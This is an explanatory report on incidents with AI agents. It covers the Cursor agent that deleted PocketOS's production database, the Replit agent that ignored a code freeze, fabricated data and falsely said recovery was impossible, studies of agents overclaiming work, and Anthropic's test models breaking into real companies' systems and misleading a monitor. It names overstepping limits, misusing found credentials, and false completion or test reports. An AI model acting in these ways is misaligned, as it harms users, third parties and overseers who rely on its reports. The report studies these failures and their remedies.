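PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It hosts its systems with Railway, a cloud provider. On Friday 24 April 2026, PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, before he had the data back, founder Jer Crane published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which blames both Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Abdelwahab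 agree on most of what happened, though neither published a full log of the session.

### One request to Railway

The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into what Crane calls a "credential mismatch". Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk storage that holds a database's files. It searched for the Railway API token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a site.

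The agent then sent Railway's API a web request with this instruction:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Railway's server accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume that held the production database, without requiring confirmation. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. The volume's backups were no longer visible, and the newest copy he could find was three months old.

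On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane loaded the three-month-old copy and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no accounts in the restored database, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

### The guess about staging

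When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had assumed, without checking, that deleting a staging volume through the API would affect only staging. No check on names or syntax could have caught this mistake, because the volume existed, the API supported the operation and the token was genuine.

The way Railway organises storage suggests how the guess could have been wrong even if the agent had found the volume in staging. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, such as staging or production. The agent's request named a volume but no environment. Simplified code in an earlier post by Abdelwahab, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, loops through all the matching instances of a volume and deletes each one. If staging and production each had an instance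 of the same volume, a request meant for staging could have deleted both.

The agent's explanation mentions this possibility: the agent wrote that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier. But Abdelwahab describes the target only as "a production volume", so the agent may have picked the wrong identifier. The published accounts don't show which happened.

Either way, the agent could have tested its guess first with a read-only query to the same API, which can return the details of a volume in a particular environment. Railway's documentation also warned that the deletion call "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". The agent wrote that it had not read the documentation on how volumes work across environments.

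### What the token allowed

An API server checks whether a token permits a request, but it can't check the belief that led an agent to send it. The agent's token covered production, so the server would permit the request even though the agent was wrong about staging. If the token had worked only in staging, the server should have refused the request.

According to Abdelwahab, the token had account-wide scope, the broadest that Railway offers. Crane says he did not know that a token he made for domains could delete volumes, and that nothing warned him when he created it. Abdelwahab partly concedes this, writing that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

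Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a version from before the incident, lists project tokens that work in only one environment, so Crane goes too far when he claims that Railway's tokens could not be limited by environment. The reference also tells customers not to share account-wide tokens with anyone. But Crane is right that none of the tokens was limited to one kind of operation, so he couldn't have made one that could only change domains.

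That weakens Abdelwahab's reply that "the right scope existed". Custom domains usually belong to the live site, so the narrowest token that might have worked for Crane's purpose was a project token for the production environment, which also contained the database. That token might still have been able to delete the volume, and it might not have been able to manage the domains. In a later forum thread, *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, a user reports that Railway refuses project tokens for some routine changes to a service, and that the next narrowest choice is a token for the whole workspace.

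Customers had raised the problem before. One, mariocodesforfun, asked on Railway's forum for read-only access and learned that a token inherits the permissions of the user who creates it. A company could therefore add a user with a restricted role and create the token from that account, but this is not obvious to someone who only wants to change a web address.

### How Railway recovered the data

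Early reports described the loss as permanent. ForkLog's *AI Agent Cursor Deletes Startup's Database in Nine Seconds* reported that recovery was impossible. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary, lists "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery. The story came from Crane's post, which he wrote more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

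Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also mentions the recovery, which makes it more accurate than the same site's entry on Gupta's files.

Railway keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Abdelwahab says the agent's request had also made PocketOS's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Crane had assumed those backups were gone because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway has not said which of these copies it used.

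Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say that the restoration took 30 minutes once they had made contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, ABC News). By then, PocketOS had been without its current data for about two days. Most of that delay came before the restoration began, even though Crane had posted a public message to Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion.

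Another Railway customer had a worse experience eleven days before the PocketOS incident. On 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgres volume lost* deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same `volumeDelete` call, and asked whether Railway had an earlier snapshot. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent but did not mention disaster backups, and the thread later closed automatically. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, which may have helped him get a different answer, but like Grigorev, he could not have relied on getting one.

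### The agent's confession and the rules it quoted

Crane calls the agent's explanation a confession and treats it as proof of what went wrong. The explanation opens with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", apparently a line from the agent's instructions, then lists the principles the agent had violated. Futurism cautions that Crane's account is "not wholly reliable" because it depends so much on the agent's diagnosis of itself.

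The model wrote the confession when asked afterwards why it had deleted the database. Its context contained the earlier commands and results, along with any reasoning it had written down. It had no separate record of what caused it to choose the command, so it had to construct a plausible reason. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents tend to give users answers that please them. An angry customer who asks for an explanation is likely to get an apology that accepts all the blame, whatever caused the deletion.

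Some of the confession would be easy to verify. A session log would show whether anyone had asked for the deletion and whether the agent had opened the documentation or looked up the volume. The confession also says the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Unless the model wrote this down before it sent the request, the confession is the only evidence for it. The agent may never have considered which environment the volume was in.

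Clearer names might have helped if the agent had mistaken a production volume for a staging one, but they would do little if it never considered which kind it was deleting. Railway confirms that the agent deleted a production volume while trying to fix something unrelated, which is enough to show that it acted without knowing what the request would do.

The confession also quotes a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Crane says the quoted rules match his project's instructions and Cursor's published ones, and he concludes that two safeguards failed at once. But git is a program for tracking versions of code, so this rule did not cover deleting a cloud volume, and the model applied it to the deletion only afterwards.

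The rule against guessing did apply, but a model can follow it only if it detects that it is guessing. As Crane writes, system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) are "advisory, not enforcing". Even a perfectly worded rule can only make a bad command less likely, because the program that executes the commands will still run one that breaks the rule.

### The dispute over responsibility

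The case against the model is that it could safely have stopped and asked, since a credential mismatch in staging was no emergency. Crane anticipates the objection that he should have bought a better model, and points out that he was already using Anthropic's flagship. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from July, describes a similar mistake by a newer model, Claude Opus 5, which confused a production environment with a test one and destroyed a database that backups only partly restored.

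The best defence of the model is that every model makes some mistakes, so whoever connects one to live systems has to plan for them. Cooper agrees. In Latent Space's *Railway*, a podcast interview from May 2026, he says that an agent working on production without safe ways to copy data and test changes will eventually destroy the database.

Cursor's program ran the command, so it had the last chance to ask a person before the request left the computer. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He also cites a December 2025 incident in which the agent ran more commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to keep the agent from making changes until the user approves.

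In Cursor's defence, programmers routinely use the `curl` command for harmless web requests. To flag this one as dangerous, a filter would have had to parse the request and account for what `volumeDelete` does at Railway. Crane also doesn't say whether he was using Plan Mode or had told Cursor to ask before running commands, so it is hard to judge whether a safeguard failed or was switched off. Tom's Hardware found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic in the days after the incident.

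Railway mainly argues that its API carried out a request with a valid token, as APIs normally do. Deployment scripts run unattended and depend on this, and they cannot type a volume's name into a confirmation box. A commenter at The Daily WTF makes the same argument, that most cloud providers treat valid credentials as sufficient proof of intent. Another replies that Amazon's deletion protection, which Grigorev turned on after his outage, requires two separate requests. Needing a second request might have made the agent pause, even if its token authorised both.

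The best argument against Railway comes from its own posts, which show that it already considered immediate deletion too dangerous for people. According to Abdelwahab's earlier post, only an administrator could delete a volume in the dashboard, with a two-factor login check if the account had one. Railway then emailed the administrators and waited 48 hours before deleting the volume. The API call skipped the wait, and Railway's staff knew this, because one of them had explained it to antjanlaban. Cooper told ABC that a "rogue customer AI" had called "a legacy endpoint". Yet shortly before the incident, Railway's documentation presented that call as the normal way to delete a volume through the API and didn't mark it as outdated.

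The case against PocketOS is that it left a powerful token in a file the agent could read and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. The first criticism is weaker than it looks, since Crane did not know how powerful the token was and Railway admits that its process was unclear. The second is harder to answer because Railway's documentation disclosed the weakness of its volume backups. A user named tlonny had also asked about it on the forum, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, and another user had recommended keeping a copy elsewhere.

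All four contributed, but Railway could have limited the damage most easily, without having to predict what an agent would believe about staging. It had already built a 48-hour delay, and applying it to one more API call took the company only a few days once the incident became public.

### Which of Railway's changes would have helped

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that volume deletions through the API can now be undone for 48 hours. Abdelwahab describes the other changes and plans. If the agent sent the same request with the same token today, they would have these effects:

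| Railway's response | Effect on the same chain of events |
|---|---|
| API deletions wait 48 hours | The database may go offline, but PocketOS can undo the deletion |
| The deletion of backups also waits | PocketOS does not lose its recent backups at once |
| A review of how customers create tokens | Helps only if the customer chooses a token that cannot delete production volumes |
| Guardrails, a set of limits on what team members can do | None, because the two limits available in April concerned public web addresses and network connections |
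| Special tools for agents, with short-lived tokens | None if the agent can still find an old token and call the API directly |

None of these would have stopped the agent from sending the request. The first would have turned a two-day crisis into a short outage, because Crane noticed the loss within minutes. The window is less useful for data that people rarely look at. If an agent deletes an archive on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, the 48 hours have already passed.

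The token problem mostly remains. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single environment, but none limited to particular operations, although apps that customers log in to through Railway can have narrower permissions. The document does state that an account token can perform any action its owner can. In other documentation, Railway advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access.

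A delayed deletion can also confuse whoever requested it. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, a customer complains that every method of deleting a volume reported success but left the volume in place. The customer had also tried attaching it to a temporary service and deleting the service. Railway replied automatically that the volume was already scheduled for permanent deletion. An agent in the same position could conclude that its command had failed and try something more drastic.

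The undo also doesn't cover every way to lose a volume's contents. On 7 May, a week after the changelog, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a production volume. The reply was that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period, but that if the customer had wiped the volume instead, there was "no path forward". Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent that wiped the volume could therefore cause the loss Crane first thought he had suffered, unless Railway again found a copy of its own.

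For such cases, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends regularly exporting the database to separate storage, and describes these exports as the only copies that survive the deletion of a volume or project. But its example puts them in a storage bucket inside the same project, where an agent with an account-wide token might be able to delete them too. The guide also allows storage outside Railway, which a Railway token can't reach.

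## Replit, July 2025, and false claims of testing, recovery and compliance

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company whose website lets people build software by describing it, deleted Jason Lemkin's production database and then told him that recovery was impossible. Lemkin tried a restore anyway, and it worked. He is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, an events business and online community for people who start software companies, and he posted about the project on X almost daily. In those posts, he also accused the agent of inventing data and misreporting tests. Many later accounts don't distinguish between these false statements and the deletion.

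### A code freeze that existed only as text

Lemkin had told the agent to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", which Fortune (2025) describes as a protective "code and action freeze". The freeze was only an instruction in the agent's context, like the rules that PocketOS's agent quoted after breaking them. Replit had no setting that could enforce it, and according to Lemkin's company, SaaStr, a true freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". On 20 July, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken another freeze seconds after he posted about the problem.

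According to the agent's messages, as reported in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), it ran `npm run db:push`. This command starts a project script that usually changes the database's structure to match the code, which can delete tables and their data. The live app and the development version shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so a command meant for development affected the live records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable".

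Other details depend on the agent's own account. The usual count of lost records, 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, comes from its admission, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building with Replit for about nine days. It said it had "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing. Like the PocketOS confession, this explanation was written afterwards, and it doesn't account for why a database with more than 2,000 records would look empty. The published messages don't show whether the queries were wrong or the records had disappeared before the agent ran the command it blamed.

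Lemkin's account has also changed. In a later SaaStr guide, he quotes the agent's "exact message", but the wording doesn't match the July screenshots. The quoted message opens with "JFC", an exclamation he had used himself in a July post about the recovery.

### Invented people and false test reports

Lemkin complained about false reports before he posted about the deletion. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* gives 17 July as the date he wrote that the agent kept "covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports" and was "lying about our unit test". A unit test checks one small part of a program. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he said in a LinkedIn video that the agent had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

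OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written summary, reverses this order and describes the fake data as an attempt to cover up the deletion. SaaStr also writes that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but doesn't quote a message that shows this. In the screenshots, Lemkin asks whether the agent deleted the database without permission, and the agent answers yes.

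The evidence for the false test reports is weaker than for the deletion because it consists of Lemkin's complaints, which don't identify the test or show its real result. Masad's reply, as LatestLY reports it, covers the deletion, the freeze and the recovery but not invented data or tests. Lemkin's claim is still plausible, because researchers have since found many similar reports in other people's coding sessions.

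A false test report can let real faults through. Suppose ten of an agent's 100 changes are faulty, and an engineer who checked every change would find eight of them. If the agent reports that all 100 passed their tests, the engineer might check only a quarter of them. She would then find about two faults, and eight would reach customers instead of two.

### The claim that recovery was impossible

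A false claim that data can't be recovered can also stop people from checking. The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and that every version of his database had been destroyed. He then found that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start documentation, which said a rollback reverses "any database changes". Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. If so, the false claim can be explained without any intent to deceive Lemkin, because the model lacked the information and generated a plausible answer without marking it as a guess.

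The false claim probably delayed Lemkin by less than a day. LatestLY reproduces his posts about the deletion and the successful rollback, both dated 18 July. SaaStr says the claim "nearly prevented data recovery". Gupta, who got a similar message from Gemini CLI, at first accepted that his files were gone. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge the agent's statement if it happened again.

Published accounts also kept repeating the false claim that the data could not be recovered, even after it had been. The OECD entry records "permanent data loss". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported on 23 July that Lemkin had "no ability to roll back the changes", although it also quotes Masad on Replit's backups. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* correctly describes the claim as false but still lists "significant data loss".

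Masad announced that Replit would make the agent search the company's documentation. This should help the agent answer general questions about what Replit can restore, but checking whether a particular customer's saved copy is complete requires a trial restore.

Replit also separated development from production. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot modify the original. If someone removes a production database by mistake, Replit's support staff can recover it for up to seven days afterward. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and waits for approval. A hurried user could lose data anyway. For example, if the user doesn't confirm that a column has been renamed, Replit drops the old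 column's contents. These safeguards don't prevent the agent from saying that a test passed when it didn't.

### How often agents report work they have not done

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from everyday work. It compared 435 reports that agents had written for developers, one from each session, with records of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 reports had three or more such claims. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had chosen to log them, so the rate inside companies could be different.

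Most of these reports exaggerated the results of real work. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69% did the same. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded its changes to the wrong place. Another reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line that showed only that the checker had run on 236 files.

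In a case from the same set that resembles the cloud incidents, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was of the previous version, and the new one hadn't started. An engineer who believed the report would think the fault was fixed while customers were still running into it.

Even small errors spread into other records. One agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when it had created 4 new tasks and the total was 10. After someone noticed, the agent had to recount, correct a project file and get that correction into the shared code. Across 286 challenged cases, correcting the error took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking, and false claims nobody noticed.

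Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured a narrower kind of false report under controlled conditions. They asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 files and to state how much they had covered. A program then checked which files the agents had opened, counting a whole file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

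Agents left at least one file completely unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues combine these into a "misleading" rate of 80%, but failing to mention a gap is a lesser fault than making a false claim. Agents made an explicit false claim in 36% of all runs.

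These rates don't carry over to ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the tasks unusually hard for that family of models. Context limits don't explain the behaviour in the proprietary models, since every collection fitted within each model's limit.

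The researchers had planted defects in the files to see what the false claims concealed. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most, 77%, but their readers at least knew that someone still had to check the rest.

AI companies have begun to track the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic reports scores for "false completion claims" in the system cards (documents describing a model's tests and risks) for its Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misbehaviours seen in coding work. OpenAI blamed similar false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The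 later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. Nobody has published results for the same models without this training, so the figure doesn't show that the training failed.

A second model can catch many of these claims if it sees the record of the work. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the agent's earlier commands and results. It caught 87% of the claims that the researchers had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. The same model caught only 60% when it was just asked to look for unfaithful claims. The checker may share some errors with the researchers' labels, so its true accuracy could be lower.

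An easier remedy is to include the evidence in the report. Yang and colleagues recommend that each claim of success include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and what remains untested. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plug-in with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plug-in hung. An accurate report would have been that the plug-in had passed the simulated test but had not yet been tried in the real program.

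### From an agent's summary to a customer's contract

A user can discover that a plug-in hangs by starting it, but can't tell from using an app whether its disk is encrypted, because the app works the same either way. In a later SaaStr article, Lemkin warns that agents will claim a login system is "enterprise-grade secure" when they are "just making stuff up". He recommends asking the agent to show its code and explain its logic. The code is useful evidence, but the explanation is just another claim from the same agent.

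A compliance claim is a statement that a system meets a law, a standard or a contract. Some claims cover one setting, such as "this storage is encrypted", but others are much broader. In a SOC 2 report, for example, an independent accountant examines a company's controls over security and related matters, including how people work, such as how quickly the company removes a former employee's access. An agent that has written some storage settings therefore cannot know that "this setup meets SOC 2", even if every setting is right.

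No public account appears to trace a cascade that began with an agent's false compliance claim, so this example is hypothetical. An engineer asks an agent for encrypted storage for customer records. The agent adds an encryption field that the server ignores, as in the earlier Kubernetes example, so the disk stays unencrypted by default. The agent reports that the storage is encrypted, and the engineer pastes that statement into a ticket and closes it. Months later, a compliance officer collects closed tickets as evidence for an audit. A salesperson then sees encryption marked complete in the audit file and agrees to a contract that promises encryption for all customer data.

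| Stage | Claim | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | "The storage is encrypted" | The disk's identifier and its encryption setting, read from the cloud provider after creation |
| Ticket | "Encryption: done" | The same reading, made by a person or program other than the agent, with the date |
| Audit file | "The company encrypts stored data" | The provider's full list of disks and their settings over the audit period |
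| Contract | "All customer data is encrypted" | A list of everywhere the company keeps customer data, including backups and logs, with a check of each |

The claim gets broader at every stage. Even if the agent had been right about one disk, the claim in the contract could still be false because a backup was unencrypted. The evidence for the ticket would not be enough for the audit file, and a setting that was correct in March may have changed by June.

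The claim also starts to look better supported than it is. By the time the customer signs, it appears in a ticket, an audit file and a contract, and the last two seem authoritative because they come from people whose job is to be careful. But all three repeat one sentence from the agent, so comparing the contract with the audit file will reveal no conflict. Only a new check with the cloud provider could expose the mistake.

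If a copy of the disk leaks, the company may have to tell customers that their data was readable, and it will have broken a contractual promise even though no employee knowingly lied. Encrypting the disk then would protect future data but not undo the leak. The company would also have to correct the audit file and find every other contract with the same promise.

### Models as judges of security

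A company could ask a second model to review the first one's work against a security standard. In a similar task from Smyth and colleagues, agents had to summarise the security of a cloud system described in 100 Terraform files and recommend what to fix first. The planted defect was a fraud alarm with its response switched off. An agent that skips the file containing the alarm can't report the defect, even if it claims to have read everything.

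*How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026) had several models check the files that control automated building and testing on GitHub against a list of recommended practices. The models agreed on structural matters such as naming but disagreed on security. Nearly half of the disputed cases still needed a person's judgement, often because the answer depended on the project's purpose, which the file didn't show. The study calls it "unjustified" to treat the models' answers as authoritative. It also found that few projects followed even basic security recommendations, so a reviewer that approves whatever is common would approve many weak settings.

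*ReCon* (2026) tested eight open models on 93 controls from ISO 27002, an international security standard, and compared their judgements with those of human experts. The models judged only organisations' written policies. A correct answer could show that a company's policy requires encryption, but an auditor would also need separate evidence that the company's disks are encrypted.

Ordinary security scanners apply fixed rules and give the same answer each time, but the rules differ between scanners. When Vargas and colleagues told a Claude Opus model exactly which checks to satisfy, 93 of its 134 valid Terraform files passed Trivy but failed Checkov. An agent could truthfully report that those 93 files had "passed a security scan" and leave out the scan they failed. Other people can repeat the scan if the report names the scanner, its version and the rules it applied. The result still covers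 only the file, and the live system may have changed since Terraform last applied it.

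## Anthropic, 2026: models that acted on real systems during tests

In a set of security tests, the false statement came from Anthropic rather than the model, unlike in most of the earlier cases. The company told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet reachable. Several Claude models then broke into the systems of real organisations.

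The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to measure hacking ability. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a secret, called the flag, on another machine. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, provided the environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt didn't limit where the model could look for the flag. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, because Anthropic wanted to measure their full ability.

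Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the access.

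Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how likely a model with an open connection is to attack a stranger's systems, because the total includes runs in which the model may never have looked beyond its assigned target. The review also missed at least one case, which Anthropic found in August.

### A fictional company with a real company's name

Irregular had given one fictional target a name that matched a real company's web domain. In four of the six runs, a model attacked the real company. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found the real company's website. It downloaded user records, deleted an account and stopped only when it lost access.

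Checking that the name existed would not have shown whether the website belonged to the exercise. The model inferred that it did because the name matched and the site was reachable, but the match was a coincidence and the site was reachable because of a configuration mistake.

Opus 4.7 did recognise that the company was real. Anthropic says in its September report that it paused copies of the run at various points to question the model. The model said that the company was real in 89% of its answers and that it had permission to access the system in 75%. When asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not extend that far.

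Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the original run after changing the evidence it saw. With the evidence unchanged, the model went on to access the company's system in about 69% of restarts. A registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference (67%). A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that access was just reading. A note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore kept going because it believed it had permission, and more proof that the company was real would not have stopped it.

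### A package that existed only in a fictional document

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a made-up company's setup instructions for staff to install a Python package from PyPI, but no package of that name existed. Mythos 5 registered the name, expecting the company's computers to install whatever it published. This differed from slopsquatting because the name came from the exercise, not from a model's guess.

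The package was on the real PyPI for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed it in that time. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. One company's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's database.

Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet long before it published anything. At its 81st action, it noted that PyPI's defence against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At the next, it reasoned that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates and because the systems' clocks showed 2026. The authorities were genuine and the year was correct. In one of Anthropic's later tests, a model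 stated the mistaken belief behind the second reason, that the real year was 2025. When the security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

To measure this bias, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so for only three results (about 1%) and had described 72% as part of the simulation.

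That comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the copies had not read the prompt, which said there was no internet access. A model that trusts its operator has some reason to interpret an ambiguous result as simulated. This is a weaker explanation for another experiment, in which Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of restarts in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45% of restarts, about as often as before. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

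The model's answers also changed as the run went on. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the 250th action, that share had fallen to about 15%. It fell almost to zero after the program running the model replaced the early part of the run with a summary, and was still near zero when the model published the package. A second summary raised it to about 40%.

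The false explanation also misled a second model. Anthropic uses a Claude model to look for dangerous behaviour in records of other models' work, and tested this monitor on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

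### Impossible tasks and missing exits

The third incident involved an unreleased research model whose target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet and tested at length whether the internet was real. It concluded it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one that belonged to an unrelated company. Later it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

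In July, Anthropic expressed cautious optimism because the newest of the three models was the only one to stop after recognising that its target was real. The September experiments make that stop look more like luck. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it recognised the target was real and let it take up to ten actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of restarts, though it might have stopped later in some of the others.

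Anthropic got much better results in another experiment, where its instructions allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic disclosed it in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. The task was now impossible, so the model tried to abandon it, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it found the open connection, got into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

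This model never described its surroundings as simulated. It referred to the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and considered in only 1% that they might belong to someone unrelated. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others and doesn't consider it more severe. After finding it, the company searched about 481 million run transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

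### Anthropic's change of explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the program that runs the model). It argued that the models had taken real systems for simulated ones, "arguably reasonably", because the prompt said there was no internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic still held the test setup partly responsible but also named two faults in the models. The September report examines these faults in detail and calls them biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify what the model is already doing) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when that could cause harm).

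Anthropic had treated a model's account of itself as fact, as Crane did with the PocketOS agent's confession, although Anthropic at least had reasoning that the models wrote before they acted. It now regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gives the cause as an environment that accidentally gave false information to a model that believed it. That explanation doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which knew that the company was real, and it is incomplete for Mythos 5, which kept going when Anthropic added evidence against the false information. Mythos 5 could also overstep without a misconfigured connection. In a separate test that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, it took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately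 given it access.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents in Irregular's environment would have happened if the environment had been isolated as planned. Isolation would have kept the models away from real systems, but it would not have changed how they interpreted evidence.

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. Many of Claude's training tasks take place on simulated websites, which may make an uncertain model more likely to conclude that it is in a simulation. Anthropic also omitted some tasks from Mythos 5's final training that reward a model for accepting that it cannot proceed. It suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and its employees found the version trained without them more usable. Anthropic now calls omitting them a mistake.

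Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which designed the experiments and relied heavily on language models to grade them. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can examine it. It also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation with access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's view of a related document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's August risk report and did not investigate these runs.

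### Instructions instead of claims about the environment

In August, Anthropic advised testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a configuration mistake leaves internet access open, a model that trusts the claim has reason to think that whatever it reaches isn't the internet. The instruction would still apply even then.

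The same problem could occur in ordinary work. Suppose a company's prompt tells a coding agent, "You are in staging, and this database contains no customer data", but a wrong setting connects it to production. If the agent finds thousands of names and addresses, it could conclude that they are realistic test data and clear the table. An instruction not to delete any records would apply in either database.

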